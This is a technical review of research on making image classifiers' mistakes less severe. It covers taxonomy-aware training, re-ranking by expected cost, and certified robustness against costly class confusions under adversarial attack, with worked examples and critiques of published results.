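They tested six networks with untargeted attacks of increasing size. For each network, they measured the average path similarity between the wrong and true labels, and the share of errors that stayed within the correct superclass. The two scores showed almost the same trends. An epoch in the table is one pass through the training images.

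| Network | Training | Distance of errors |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 200 epochs, no attack | Closest on clean pictures |
| Adversarially trained | 200 epochs, untargeted, cap 1 | Considerably further than standard |
| Similar targets, small cap | 200 epochs, cap 1 | No better than standard |
| Similar targets, large cap | 200 epochs, cap 2.5 | No better than standard |
| Similar targets, split labels | 300 epochs, cap 2.5 | Slight improvement, but still behind standard |
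| Two stages | 200 epochs with split labels, then 100 with no attack | Closest under heavy perturbation |

Split labels count an attacked cat image pushed towards "dog" as half cat and half dog. Without them, the image still counts fully as a cat, so training teaches the network to resist the mild error that Abreu and colleagues would prefer it to make. This may be one reason the first two versions with similar targets failed. Another reason for the small cap, according to Abreu and colleagues, is that the attacks seldom reached their targets early in training.

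Resistance to near errors can be a sensible goal in itself. *Improving Adversarial Robustness with Self-Paced Hard-Class Pair Reweighting* (2022) gives more weight in training to pairs of classes that models often confuse under untargeted attacks, such as cats and dogs. If this works, attacks cause fewer errors, but distant errors may make up a larger share of them.

The two-stage network also did well on pictures with natural corruptions such as blur or changes in contrast. Abreu and colleagues tested 19 types at five levels of severity. At the highest level, the two-stage network's errors were closer than the standard network's for 15 of the 19 types. When the adversarially trained network was included in the comparison, the two-stage network was best on 9 types, the adversarially trained network on 6 and the standard network on 4. At the lowest level, the standard network was best on 11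 types and the two-stage network on the other 8.

The cause of the improvement is unclear. The two-stage network trained for 300 epochs in total, while the standard one trained for 200. The experiment also didn't include a network whose first stage used untargeted attacks or random targets, or one that learned from split labels without any attack. Any of these controls might have done as well as the two-stage network.

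*Addressing Discrepancies in Semantic and Visual Alignment in Neural Networks* (2023) extends the idea without adversarial training, by mixing pictures of similar classes. On perturbed pictures, considerably more of the resulting networks' errors fell within the correct superclass than a standard network's did. In one comparison, the benefit appeared only at larger perturbations.

### Separate networks for coarse and fine classes

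Ma and colleagues divide the task between several networks. One network chooses among the coarse groups, such as animals and vehicles, and each group has its own network for the classes inside it. They train every network separately on attacked pictures and multiply the results:

P(class) = P(group) · P(class within the group)

The classifier returns the class with the highest product, which may not be in the most probable group. For example, an attacked image of a cat might get 0.55 for "animal" and 0.45 for "vehicle". The animal network gives "cat" 0.4, and the vehicle network, which was not trained on cats, gives "truck" 0.9. The products are 0.22 and about 0.41, so the classifier returns "truck".

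An attacker can exploit this. On CIFAR-100, attacks computed on the coarse network alone failed to cause a distant error on 30.0% of pictures, while attacks on the combined classifier failed on 24.4%.

Ma and colleagues tried every distant target for each picture, with a cap of 8/255. The next table shows the share of pictures for which none succeeded. The CIFAR-100 figures are for 200 steps and 1,000 pictures.

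| Dataset and defence | One network, attacked | Several networks, attacked | One network, clean accuracy | Several networks, clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, adversarial training | 72.0% | 79.5% | 84.3% | 79.8% |
| CIFAR-10, TRADES | 79.8% | 81.2% | 79.7% | 77.8% |
| 25 classes of CIFAR-100, adversarial training | 42.2% | 52.3% | 62.0% | 57.5% |
| 25 classes of CIFAR-100, TRADES | 48.0% | 59.0% | 59.3% | 55.4% |
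| CIFAR-100, adversarial training | 24.0% | 24.4% | 58.6% | 48.5% |
| CIFAR-100, TRADES | 28.8% | 28.9% | 57.1% | 46.6% |

The gains are large for 2 and 5 groups but almost disappear for 20. On full CIFAR-100, they are only four pictures and one picture, and clean accuracy falls by about 10 points. Ma and colleagues call the improvement significant, which seems wrong for this dataset. The combined classifier also had about four times as many weights as the single network on CIFAR-100. It had fewer on CIFAR-10, so size can't explain the gain there.

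The difference may arise because 20 groups give an attacker 19 wrong fine networks, any of which might assign high confidence to a picture unlike those it was trained on. The coarse task is also harder with 20 groups.

*Rearchitecting Classification Frameworks For Increased Robustness* (2019) used a similar design earlier, in which a root classifier separates living from non-living things before other classifiers choose the final label. This split was chosen because an adversarially trained network mostly confused vehicles with other vehicles.

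Ma and colleagues also tried a simpler method that kept a single network and added a penalty for probability outside the correct group. On CIFAR-10, the penalty seemed to help under an untargeted attack, raising the share of pictures in the correct group from 84.1% to 87.4%. But when they tried every distant target, the penalty lowered the share of pictures without a distant error from 77.4% to 22.3%. Abreu and colleagues tested their two-stage network only against untargeted attacks, so this result is a strong reason to be cautious about it. CHAT passed a harder test, but that test did not try every distant species.

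Bai and colleagues also used the groups in training, adding a penalty that pulls together the network's outputs for classes in the same superclass. On CIFAR-10, accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 46.6% to 47.2% at the best point in training and from 41.9% to 43.2% at the end. Clean accuracy rose by about 1.2 points, and each epoch took about 1% longer. They did not report whether the remaining errors under attack were closer to the true class.

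### Does adversarial training bring errors closer?

Abreu and colleagues found that adversarial training made wrong predictions more distant in meaning from the correct class, on both clean and heavily perturbed images. This seems to contradict Bai and colleagues, Tian and colleagues, and Zhi and colleagues, who found that adversarially trained networks mostly confuse similar classes. But Tian and Zhi's confusion matrices cover only adversarially trained networks, so they can show that wrong predictions are closer to the correct class than chance, but not that they are closer than an ordinary network's.

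The coarse and fine accuracies that Ma and Bai publish make a direct comparison possible. The share of errors inside the correct group is

(coarse accuracy − fine accuracy) / (100% − fine accuracy)

The table applies this to clean images. The last column gives the share of additional errors that are near errors, calculated as the increase in near errors divided by the increase in all errors. The first three rows come from Ma and colleagues. The last row comes from the ResNet-18s of Bai and colleagues, who used four superclasses of CIFAR-100.

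| Dataset | Chance | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | Additional errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 47% | 85% | 84% | 83% |
| 25 classes of CIFAR-100 | 17% | 73% | 63% | 39% |
| CIFAR-100 | 4% | 35% | 27% | 13% |
| Four superclasses | About 20% | 69% | 61% | None |

In all four comparisons, the adversarially trained network's errors land much closer to the true class than chance would predict, but further from it than the ordinary network's errors. On the four superclasses, near errors became slightly rarer and distant ones increased. In one other set of figures from Ma and colleagues, the share of near errors on CIFAR-100 instead rises from 33.7% to 35.6%. The two sets can't describe the same networks, and the results on the other datasets support a fall in that share.

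These figures also fit the view of Terzi and colleagues that adversarial training mainly harms fine distinctions. On CIFAR-100, each true class has 4 near classes and 95 distant ones. If 12.5% of the additional errors go to the near classes, each near class receives about 3.1% of them and each distant class about 0.9%. Each near class therefore receives over three times as many additional errors as each distant class, but there are so many distant classes that the average distance between the true and predicted classes in an error still increases.

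Under attack, too, an average over errors doesn't reflect how many errors a network avoids. On CIFAR-10 with untargeted PGD, 80% of the errors made by Ma and colleagues' ordinary network stayed inside the correct group, compared with 76% for their adversarially trained network. But the share of all pictures that ended up in the wrong group was 20% for the ordinary network and 13% for the adversarially trained one. When the attack tried every distant target, those shares were 100% and 28%. Adversarial training therefore made this network much more directionally robust, even though its errors were slightly worse on average.

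Adversarially trained networks might make errors that look reasonable but count as distant in a taxonomy. *Exploring Misclassifications of Robust Neural Networks to Enhance Adversarial Attacks* (2021) averaged the confusion matrices of robust CIFAR-10 networks and found frequent confusion between planes and ships and between deer and frogs, pairs that often share a background. These errors stay within the vehicles or the animals. CIFAR-100's groups are narrower and sometimes arbitrary. Buses and streetcars belong to different vehicle groups, so labelling a bus "streetcar" counts as a distant error.

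This probably explains only some of the disagreement. Bai and colleagues used four superclasses that few viewers would confuse (fish, flowers, household electrical devices and people), and adversarial training still made the errors more distant. Mopuri and colleagues also say that visual patterns seldom cause confusion between classes far apart in meaning, although they studied ordinary networks.

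Even when appearance and meaning diverge, the semantically closer error isn't always better. Abreu and colleagues point out that a robot sent for cough syrup may do better to bring apple juice than prescription drugs.

**Perturbation size.** Abreu and colleagues focused on perturbations with a Euclidean length of 1.5 to 2.0. Changing all 3,072 colour values by 8/255 gives a length of about 1.74, so their attacks were similar in size to the usual ones if their colour values run from 0 to 1. However, they trained their robust network on perturbations of length at most 1, so they tested it well beyond its training range.

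Some perturbations of this size visibly change the object. In one of their examples, the attack adds a recognizable wheel to a ship, and the network labels it "automobile". *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) found that benchmark attacks made about 10% of CIFAR-10 test pictures invalid, because people no longer saw the original class clearly. Even a ten-step training attack turned one picture into something between a dog and a horse. If the new label matches what the changed picture shows, it is hardly an error, however dissimilar the new class is from the original.

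The size of the test perturbation can't explain why errors on clean pictures also fell in more distant classes. The size of the training perturbation may matter more. In the CHAT experiments, the clean severity of the networks trained without the curriculum rose from 3.21 to 3.44 and 3.76 as the cap on the training perturbation rose from 4/255 to 6/255 and 8/255. Their clean accuracy also fell, from 31.4% to 19.7%, so the more distant errors may just reflect a weaker classifier. A comparison with ordinary networks of equal accuracy would help separate the effect of the training perturbation from that of lower accuracy.

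**Features people cannot see.** Abreu and colleagues' explanation draws on *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019). According to this theory, pictures contain faint patterns that help to predict the class but that a small perturbation can reverse. Ordinary networks use these "non-robust" features, and adversarial training discourages this. Abreu and colleagues found that adversarially trained networks made errors that seemed less natural to people, although limiting a network to visible features might be expected to have the opposite effect. They suggest that the faint patterns may also contain information about which classes are similar.

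Their two-stage result fits this explanation, since the network improved only after ordinary training, when it could use non-robust features again. But the added stage also changed the length of training and the labels, and they did not measure which features the network used. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Fairness* (2020) trained separate networks on mainly robust and mainly non-robust features and found differences in accuracy between classes in both. This makes it less likely that relations between classes depend on only one kind of feature, though it doesn't directly measure how distant the errors were.

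Robust features also may not closely match the ones people use. Reznik and colleagues describe an earlier experiment on small pictures designed to make two networks disagree. When one network was adversarially trained and the other was ordinary, people tended to agree with the adversarially trained one. When both were adversarially trained, the pictures were often unrecognizable. Adversarial training may thus bring a network closer to human vision in some respects without teaching it which classes people see as alike.

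The difference between additional and average errors is the best supported of the four explanations, because it follows from published accuracies on several datasets. It explains how both findings can be true, but not why adversarial training adds so many distant errors on clean images. Lower accuracy and the loss of non-robust features are both plausible causes, but nobody seems to have tested one against the other.

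### Trials since 2025

Nobody appears to have repeated CHAT, semantically targeted training or Ma and colleagues' combination of networks in 2025 or 2026. The closest recent work concerns testing. The weighted threat in *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* should give a lower robust accuracy to a classifier that confuses an English foxhound with a fire truck than to one that confuses it with an Irish wolfhound. The three training methods haven't been tested this way, and the evidence for them still comes from ResNets on CIFAR and iNaturalist.

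## Taxonomy-aware training on ordinary images

The effect of training with class distances is easier to judge on ordinary images than on adversarial ones, because there are more experiments and some compare networks with equal error rates. In those comparisons, any difference in severity must come from which classes the networks confuse.

Bertinetto and colleagues revived the subject in 2019. They compared well-known ImageNet networks from different years and found that newer ones made far fewer mistakes, but the mistakes were about as severe. They suspected this was partly because few modern training methods used the relations between classes.

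### Two losses that use the tree

Their first method, hierarchical cross-entropy, treats a prediction as a series of choices from the root of the tree down to the class. On the toy tree of cats, dogs and trucks,

p(cat) = p(animal) · p(carnivore | animal) · p(cat | carnivore)

Ordinary cross-entropy gives the logarithms of these factors equal weight. The hierarchical version gives less weight to choices further from the root:

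L = −Σ exp(−α · depth(n)) · ln p(n | parent of n), summed over the nodes n on the path to the true class

Suppose a network shown a picture of a cat assigns a probability of 0.1 to "cat". The ordinary loss is 2.3 however the network divides the other 0.9 among the wrong classes. With α = 0.5, the hierarchical loss is about 0.5 if all of the 0.9 is on "dog" and 1.4 if it is all on "truck".

The second method, soft labels, keeps the ordinary loss but changes the target. Instead of asking for a probability of 1 for the true class C, it spreads the target over all classes:

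y(A) = exp(−β · d(A, C)) / Σ exp(−β · d(B, C)), summed over all classes B

Here d is the height of the lowest common ancestor divided by the height of the tree. With β = 4, the target for a cat is 0.78 cat, 0.21 dog and 0.01 truck. With many classes, the same β gives a very flat target. On iNaturalist's 1,010 species, each wrong species gets at least e⁻⁴ (about 0.018) times the weight of the true species, so the true species gets at most about 5% of the total.

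Both methods approach ordinary cross-entropy, the first as α falls to 0 and the second as β grows. Bertinetto and colleagues tested them with ResNet-18 networks on iNaturalist and the 608-class subset of ImageNet.

| Dataset | Loss | Error rate | Mistake severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet subset | Ordinary | 31.6% | 6.97 |
| ImageNet subset | Hierarchical, α = 0.5 | 37.2% | 6.58 |
| ImageNet subset | Soft labels, β = 5 | 37.3% | 6.62 |
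| iNaturalist | Ordinary | 44.0% | 2.43 |
| iNaturalist | Hierarchical, α = 0.1 | 44.0% | 2.33 |
| iNaturalist | Hierarchical, α = 0.5 | 52.1% | 2.16 |
| iNaturalist | Soft labels, β = 10 | 55.5% | 2.10 |

Large reductions in severity came with many more errors. The exception was hierarchical cross-entropy with α = 0.1 on iNaturalist, which lowered severity by 0.10 without reducing accuracy, but this gain seems to have depended on a weak baseline. When Garg and colleagues tuned each method separately, ordinary training had an error rate of 36.4% and a severity of 2.39. Hierarchical cross-entropy with α = 0.1 was worse on both measures, at 41.5% and 2.41.

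### The scrambled hierarchy

Bertinetto and colleagues also trained networks on randomly rearranged trees and measured the severity of errors on those same trees. The errors were much more severe than with the real tree. They conclude that a network can't learn every set of class relations equally well.

This result is partly due to the scrambled tree itself, which places many classes that look alike far apart. Networks tend to confuse such classes, so even an ordinary network would score badly on it. But the experiment also shows that training could not overcome this tendency. That is a problem for anyone who wants to replace the taxonomy with a table of harms, because some of the most harmful errors, such as mistaking a melanoma for a mole, are between classes that look alike.

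For several settings, networks trained on a scrambled tree made fewer errors overall than those trained on the real one. Bertinetto and colleagues speculate that a tree tied to appearance stops a network from using accidental patterns that lower the error rate. They did not score the scrambled-tree networks on the real tree, which would have shown how much of the improvement depends on the meaning of the classes.

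### Extra mild mistakes

*No Cost Likelihood Manipulation at Test Time for Making Better Mistakes* (Karthik, Prabhu and colleagues, 2021) counted the errors at each distance. With strong settings (α = 0.6 or β = 4), the two losses left the number of severe mistakes about the same and added many mild ones, which lowers mistake severity, the average distance over misclassified pictures. When the paper averaged over all pictures instead, no earlier method clearly beat ordinary training.

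Bertinetto and colleagues' figures allow a rough check of whether extra mild errors explain the fall in average severity. On iNaturalist, α = 0.5 added about 8 errors per 100 pictures. If the old errors had kept their distances and every new one had been at distance 1, the smallest possible, severity would have fallen from 2.43 to 2.21. It fell to 2.16, so extra mild errors can explain at most about four fifths of the fall, and some distant errors must have moved closer or disappeared. On the ImageNet subset, the extra errors could explain the whole fall if they averaged about 4.4 levels.

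### Re-ranking by expected cost

Karthik and colleagues propose leaving the network alone and changing how it picks a label. The usual rule picks the most probable class. Theirs picks the class with the lowest expected distance from the truth:

choose the k that minimizes Σ C(k, j) · p(j), summed over all classes j

C(k, j) is the distance between classes k and j. The rule is decades old, and Karthik and colleagues claim no novelty for it. Suppose a network gives a picture probabilities of 0.40 for truck, 0.35 for cat and 0.25 for dog. With tree heights of 1 between cat and dog and 3 between either and truck, the expected distances are:

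| Answer | Calculation | Expected distance |
|---|---|---|
| Truck | 0.35 × 3 + 0.25 × 3 | 1.80 |
| Cat | 0.25 × 1 + 0.40 × 3 | 1.45 |
| Dog | 0.35 × 1 + 0.40 × 3 | 1.55 |

"Truck" is the most probable class, but the rule answers "cat", because the picture probably shows an animal.

The rule never changes the answer if one class has a probability above 0.5. Let i be that class and j any other, at distance h from it. Answering j instead of i increases the distance by h when i is correct and reduces it by at most h otherwise. Since i is correct more than half the time, switching increases the expected distance. Karthik and colleagues found that modern networks assign one class a probability above 0.5 for a large share of pictures, so the rule seldom changes the label.

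This limit applies to distances, but not to harms that differ by direction. If a missed melanoma has a harm of 10 and a false alarm has a harm of 1, the rule outputs "melanoma" even at a probability of 0.2, because the expected harm is 0.8, compared with 2 for "mole". With a table of harms, the rule could change many more labels than it does with a taxonomy.

Garg and colleagues measured the effect of re-ranking, which requires no retraining, on iNaturalist over three runs. Severity fell from 2.39 to 2.33, while the error rate rose from 36.44% to 36.51%. Training with soft labels (β = 30) gave almost the same severity, 2.32, but a much higher error rate of 41.7%.

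The rule had a much larger effect on the order of the other classes, reducing the average distance of the 20 highest-ranked species from 3.25 to 1.86. However, Karthik and colleagues got a similarly large improvement with a tree whose classes they had shuffled. The rule can sort classes to fit any tree, so a better ranking is not evidence that the network has learned which classes are alike.

Re-ranking also needs calibrated probabilities, meaning that labels given with 70% confidence are right about 70% of the time. On the ImageNet subset, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 1.6 percentage points for ordinary training and 59 points for soft labels with β = 5. When Garg and colleagues applied the re-ranking rule to a network trained with β = 4, its error rate on that dataset rose from 39.0% to 82.7%.

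In *To Each Metric Its Decoding*, Plaud, Perez-Lebel and colleagues (2025) extend the rule to classifiers that may answer with a broader category. If errors are scored by the number of steps on the tree between the answer and the truth, the best answer is the most specific category with a probability above 0.5. In the example above, that is "carnivore", at 0.60. They find that the choice of rule matters more when pictures are blurred and the right answer is less certain.

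### Hierarchy-aware features

Re-ranking does not change what a network has learned. Garg and colleagues try to build the tree into the network's internal description of a picture, which they call hierarchy-aware features. The network has one classifier for each level of the tree, and all of them use the same features. Only the finest classifier learns directly from the labels. Training then adds three penalties:

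- Each coarser classifier should agree with the level below it. For example, its probability for "carnivore" should match the sum of the probabilities for cat, dog and the other carnivores.
- Pictures from different broad categories should get clearly different predictions.
- The list of weights for a broad category should point in the same direction as the sum of its members' lists.

The networks made almost exactly as many errors as those with ordinary training, so the severities are directly comparable.

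| Dataset | Test pictures | Error rate, ordinary | Error rate, hierarchy-aware | Severity, ordinary | Severity, hierarchy-aware |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 10,000 | 22.3% | 22.3% | 2.35 | 2.24 |
| iNaturalist | 40,737 | 36.4% | 36.4% | 2.39 | 2.28 |
| ImageNet subset | 15,200 | 30.6% | 30.5% | 7.05 | 7.03 |

On CIFAR-100 and iNaturalist, taxonomy-aware training left the number of errors unchanged but moved them about 0.11 levels closer to the true class on average. The improvement is real but small, and re-ranking alone achieves about half of it on iNaturalist. On the ImageNet subset, the difference is within the variation between runs.

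Jain, Karthik and Gandhi (2023), in *Test-Time Amendment with a Coarse Classifier for Fine-Grained Classification*, did better with a simpler method. They trained one network to predict species and another to predict genus, then multiplied each species' probability by that of its genus. On iNaturalist, this lowered the error rate from 36.4% to 35.3% and severity from 2.39 to 2.15. Some of the gain may come from combining two networks, which often helps even when both learn the same labels.

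### Recent comparisons

The largest difference at equal accuracy comes from a very small test. In *Hierarchical Deep Learning for Diatom Image Classification*, Ke (2025) trained two networks to recognize 82 species of diatoms, single-celled algae with glassy shells. One predicted only the species. The other predicted class, order, family, genus and species in turn, choosing each time only from the group it had just picked. Each network misclassified 67 of the 219 test images.

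| Lowest rank shared by the true and predicted species | Species-only network | Hierarchical network |
|---|---|---|
| Genus | 45 | 62 |
| Family | 1 | 0 |
| Order | 3 | 2 |
| Class | 15 | 2 |
| None | 3 | 1 |

The mean distance was 1.21 for the hierarchical network and 1.96 for the other, on a scale where a shared genus counts as 1 and no shared rank counts as 5. The difference comes from 17 pictures, and Ke trained each network once.

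A more serious problem is that the hierarchical network may already have been trained on the final test pictures. It first went through four rounds of training on larger sets of diatom pictures, while the species-only network started from ImageNet. Ke split each of the larger sets at random, with 70% for training. If the splits were independent, about 99% of the final test pictures would have been in at least one earlier training set, labelled with the broader ranks on which the hierarchical network did better. Ke used the same random seed throughout, so the splits may not be independent, but nothing in the procedure kept the test pictures out of the earlier training sets. The result needs repeating with one fixed test set.

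Liu and Zhuang provide a more reliable comparison, with three runs per method. Their H²EDL network makes a separate decision at each branch of the tree and estimates how much evidence supports it. On 100 aircraft variants from 30 manufacturers, 46.2% of its errors were predictions of another variant from the right manufacturer, compared with 38.9% for an ordinary network of similar accuracy. Liu and Zhuang also trained a network that used the tree without the evidence estimates, but left it out of this comparison, so it is unclear whether the tree alone would have had the same effect.

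The finer decisions mattered little in their skin-lesion results. Between 70% and 74% of all errors came from the choice among four broad categories at the top of the tree, and no method made that choice much better than the others.

*HemaHier* (Bozorgpour, Schüffler and colleagues, 2026) uses distances closer to clinical severity. It classifies bone-marrow cells, which belong to lineages (the lines of development that lead to different kinds of blood cell). Mistaking a cell for a slightly more mature one of the same lineage counts as a small distance, and mistaking it for a cell of another lineage counts as the largest. The paper uses these distances only to score errors. During training, the network learns the lineages and the order of the stages of maturation.

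HemaHier reportedly made fewer and milder errors than a plain classifier that used the same pretrained network. The last two columns are calculated from the published rates.

| Dataset | Cells | Error rate, plain | Error rate, HemaHier | Errors crossing lineages, plain | Errors crossing lineages, HemaHier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UKA1 | 8,566 | 27.9% | 26.0% | 36% | 37% |
| UKA2 | 9,118 | 11.6% | 10.5% | 31% | 30% |
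| MLLv1 | 171,374 | 18.5% | 15.8% | 69% | 67% |

HemaHier clearly reduced the number of errors but hardly made the remaining ones milder. Fewer cells ended up in the wrong lineage, which is useful in a clinic, but this was mostly because the classifier was more accurate overall. HemaHier also added 5 million trainable weights, far more than a plain classifier needs, which could account for some of the gain.

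Class relations can also be supplied as text. *Making Better Mistakes in CLIP-Based Zero-Shot Classification with Hierarchy-Aware Language Prompts* uses a language model to describe each class by comparing it with its neighbours in the tree and naming its broader categories. CLIP then uses these descriptions without further training. On 25,250 food photographs, replacing CLIP's standard descriptions with the new ones lowered severity from 2.45 to 2.42 and left accuracy at 93.86%. Re-ranking the standard predictions also lowered severity to 2.42.

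On the other four datasets, with 3,783 to 24,950 test pictures each, the new descriptions were more accurate than the standard ones, which makes severity harder to compare. An earlier method that also uses a language model but not the tree is a better control. On 5,794 bird photographs, the two methods were almost equally accurate (66.90% with the tree and 66.98% without), and severity was 1.19 with the tree and 1.21 without.

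When accuracy was equal and the test set was large, using the tree moved errors at most about a tenth of a level closer to the true class. The larger effects come from smaller test sets or from methods that also changed the number of errors.

### Why this does not settle what happens under attack

These experiments measured a network's errors on unaltered test images, and those errors are mostly between classes that look alike. Directional robustness depends on the worst label an attacker can produce, which none of the experiments tested.

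The networks also lacked adversarial training. In the attack experiments described earlier, PGD could make undefended networks predict nearly any distant label, and there is little reason to expect that training with a different loss on ordinary images would prevent this. Reducing the severity of ordinary errors by 0.1 levels makes no difference under attack if every attacked image can be classified as a "truck".

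Re-ranking corrects a distant label only when the network is unsure. A targeted attack can therefore defeat it by raising the probability of "truck" above 0.5, after which the rule cannot change the answer. An attacker who knows the rule can also target the expected distances directly. The results on blurred pictures do not show that re-ranking resists these attacks, because blur makes a network less certain, whereas an attack can make it confidently wrong.

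Bertinetto and colleagues suggest that the tension between accuracy and the severity of mistakes may be related to the one between accuracy and robustness, but they did not test this. Testing it would mean combining their losses, or hierarchy-aware features, with adversarial training, and then attacking the resulting networks towards each distant class. Untargeted attacks would not be enough, because Ma and colleagues' penalty for probability outside the correct group, which has much the same purpose as hierarchical cross-entropy, seemed to help only against untargeted attacks.

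## Proofs and certificates for costly class pairs

A failed attack does not prove that a classifier is safe, because a stronger attack might succeed. A certificate proves that no perturbation up to a given size can make the classifier give a particular wrong label to a particular picture. A picture of a cat might have a certificate against "truck" but none against "dog".

An attack can miss a harmful perturbation, and a proof can fail when none exists, so attacks give a lower bound on the share of vulnerable images and certificates give an upper bound. If an attack makes a classifier label 20% of cat images "truck", and certificates rule this out for 70%, then between 20% and 30% of cat images are vulnerable.

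### A bound for each pair of classes

Zhang and Evans build on a certification method that Wong and Kolter published in 2018. For a true class y and a wrong class t, the method uses the margin z(y) − z(t), the difference between the two classes' scores. If this margin stays positive under every allowed perturbation, y always scores higher than t, so the classifier cannot predict t.

Finding the smallest possible margin exactly would take too long because of the network's ReLUs, units that return their input if it is positive and 0 otherwise. The method works out the range of inputs each unit can receive and replaces the bent line of the unit's graph with a triangle that contains it. If the input can range from −1 to 3, for example, an input of 0 really produces 0, but the triangle allows any output from 0 to 0.75. This makes the problem much easier and yields a number J(y, t) that is never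 larger than the true smallest margin. If J is positive, the picture has a certificate against t, but the true margin may still be positive when J is negative.

The cost matrix C determines which of these bounds matter. Suppose only mistakes between animals and vehicles have a cost. A picture of a cat then needs a certificate against each of the four vehicle classes. It can have all four even if the network labels it "dog", as long as "cat" always outscores the vehicles. Zhang and Evans use "cost-sensitive robust error" for the share of pictures that lack at least one of the certificates they need.

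For costs of different sizes they use the robust cost:

robust cost = (1/N) · Σ C(y, t) · [1 if J(y, t) < 0, otherwise 0], summed over N pictures and all costly targets t

If a cat image has no certificate against "car" or "truck", the robust cost includes the costs of both errors, although an attacker can cause only one at a time. The robust cost can therefore exceed the worst harm an attacker could do.

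The training loss has two parts:

L = cross-entropy on unperturbed pictures + α · log(1 + Σ C(y, t) · exp(−J(y, t)))

Training averages the second part within each costly class, sums these averages, and weights the total by the constant α. With a single target of cost 1, the logarithm is 0.13 when J is 2 and 2.13 when J is −2. Raising the cost to 10 increases the value at J = 2 to 0.86. Targets with no cost add nothing. WPGD uses its class distances only to guide an attack, so it offers no such guarantee.

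### What the training achieved

Zhang and Evans compared these networks with a baseline trained by Wong and Kolter's method, which treats all errors alike. They capped perturbations at 0.2 for MNIST, with pixel values from 0 to 1, and at 2/255 for CIFAR-10. The baseline misclassified 3.39% of unperturbed images on MNIST and 31.80% on CIFAR-10.

| Costly mistake | No certificate, baseline | No certificate, cost-sensitive | Clean error, cost-sensitive |
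|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST: 4 as 9 | 10.08% | 1.02% | 3.00% |
| MNIST: any other digit as 1 | 2.23% | 0.14% | 3.29% |
| MNIST: odd digit as any other | 14.45% | 9.97% | 3.30% |
| CIFAR-10: cat as airplane | 9.30% | 2.60% | 28.63% |
| CIFAR-10: frog as bird | 19.90% | 1.20% | 27.88% |
| CIFAR-10: dog as any other class | 57.20% | 28.90% | 30.69% |
| CIFAR-10: animal as vehicle | 16.67% | 7.42% | 26.65% |
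| CIFAR-10: vehicle as animal | 12.07% | 8.00% | 27.60% |

The gains were generally larger when fewer mistakes had a cost. Graded costs also worked. When mistaking a vehicle for an animal cost ten times as much as mistaking it for another vehicle, the robust cost fell from 4.18 to 3.10.

The result for 4 and 9 is encouraging for anyone who wants to use harms instead of distances, because these digits look alike and the baseline was much weaker on such pairs than on dissimilar ones. Bertinetto and colleagues' results with scrambled trees suggested that networks have trouble learning to separate classes that look alike, but here training protected such a pair in one direction. Part of the gain may come from the network answering "4" more readily. A program that labels every picture "4" would never mistake a 4 for a 9, so a certified share means little unless the clean error is reported with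 it.

On CIFAR-10, cost-sensitive training also lowered the clean error, which seems suspicious because accuracy and robustness usually conflict. This is probably because the baseline's loss has no term for unperturbed images and no α to adjust. A fairer control would use the new loss with the same cost for every mistake. Without that control, it is unclear how much of either improvement comes from the cost matrix.

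### Certificates from a noisy vote

Wong and Kolter's method becomes too slow for large networks. Randomized smoothing, which Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter developed in 2019, avoids this by treating the network as a black box. It makes many copies of a picture, adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each, and returns the label that the network gives most often.

Changing the picture by a distance d shifts all the noisy copies by d too. If d is small compared with σ, the old and new copies largely overlap, so the vote cannot change much. A class with vote share p can rise to at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) + d/σ) and fall to at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The leading class, with share p(A), is safe from a rival with share p(B) until these two limits meet, at the distance

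r = (σ/2) · [Φ⁻¹(p(A)) − Φ⁻¹(p(B))]

This distance is the certified radius, measured as the Euclidean length of the perturbation. The standard radius uses the runner-up as the rival. *Provably Cost-Sensitive Adversarial Defense via Randomized Smoothing* (Xin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) instead uses the costly class with the most votes. That class can't have more votes than the runner-up, so the new radius is never smaller than the standard radius, and is larger whenever the runner-up isn't a costly class.

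Take a picture of a cat for which 60% of the votes are for "cat", 38% for "dog" and 2% for "truck". With σ = 0.5 and a perturbation of length 0.5, the results are:

| Rival | Certified radius | Highest share the rival can reach | Lowest share "cat" can fall to | Certificate at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.14 | 76% | 23% | No |
| Truck | 0.58 | 15% | 23% | Yes |

No perturbation of length 0.5 can change the vote to "truck". A perturbation of that length might change it to "dog", but the missing certificate doesn't prove that such a perturbation exists.

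In practice the vote shares are estimates, so the certificate holds only with a chosen level of confidence. The usual procedure computes a lower limit for the leader's share and assumes that all remaining votes could belong to one rival. In the example, that would allow "truck" 40% of the votes and reduce its radius to 0.13. Xin and colleagues therefore also compute a separate upper limit for each costly class's share and keep the larger of the two resulting radii.

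The sampling takes a lot of compute. According to *RRISE* (2026), certifying ImageNet's 50,000 validation images takes over 1,500 GPU-hours, with up to 100,000 noisy copies per image.

### How much the costs help

Xin and colleagues also train networks to enlarge the costly radii, using a method they call Margin-CS. The next table shows the share of CIFAR-10 cats with a certificate at length 0.5, using σ = 0.5. The middle column is for a simpler method, which gives cats more weight in ordinary noisy training.

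| Costly labels for a cat | Noisy training | Noisy training, cats weighted | Margin-CS |
|---|---|---|---|
| All nine other classes | 22.3% | 50.6% | 54.8% |
| Bird, deer and dog | 33.6% | 64.3% | 80.4% |
| Dog only | 50.4% | 72.3% | 92.4% |
| Overall clean accuracy | 65.4% | 64.2% | 67.3–67.5% |

The first column appears to describe a single network, since the training used there ignores the costs and the accuracy is the same in all three rows. If so, narrowing the list of costly labels more than doubled the share of cats with a certificate, without retraining. Most of the further gain in the first row comes from giving cats more weight.

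The costly label in the last comparison is "dog", one of the classes most similar to "cat". These experiments therefore support protection for chosen pairs in general but do not measure protection against distant errors. Xin and colleagues also set the radius to 0 for every picture the network misclassifies, so a cat labelled "dog" would count as a failure even if "truck" were the only costly label. Zhang and Evans could still count that picture as safe.

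The published robust costs are harder to trust than the percentages. With one costly label, the definitions make the robust cost proportional to the share of cats without a certificate. But noisy training certifies 50.4% of cats and has a cost of 0.18, while a weighted version of another method certifies 80.4% and has a higher cost, 0.31. The costs and percentages therefore cannot both follow the stated definitions.

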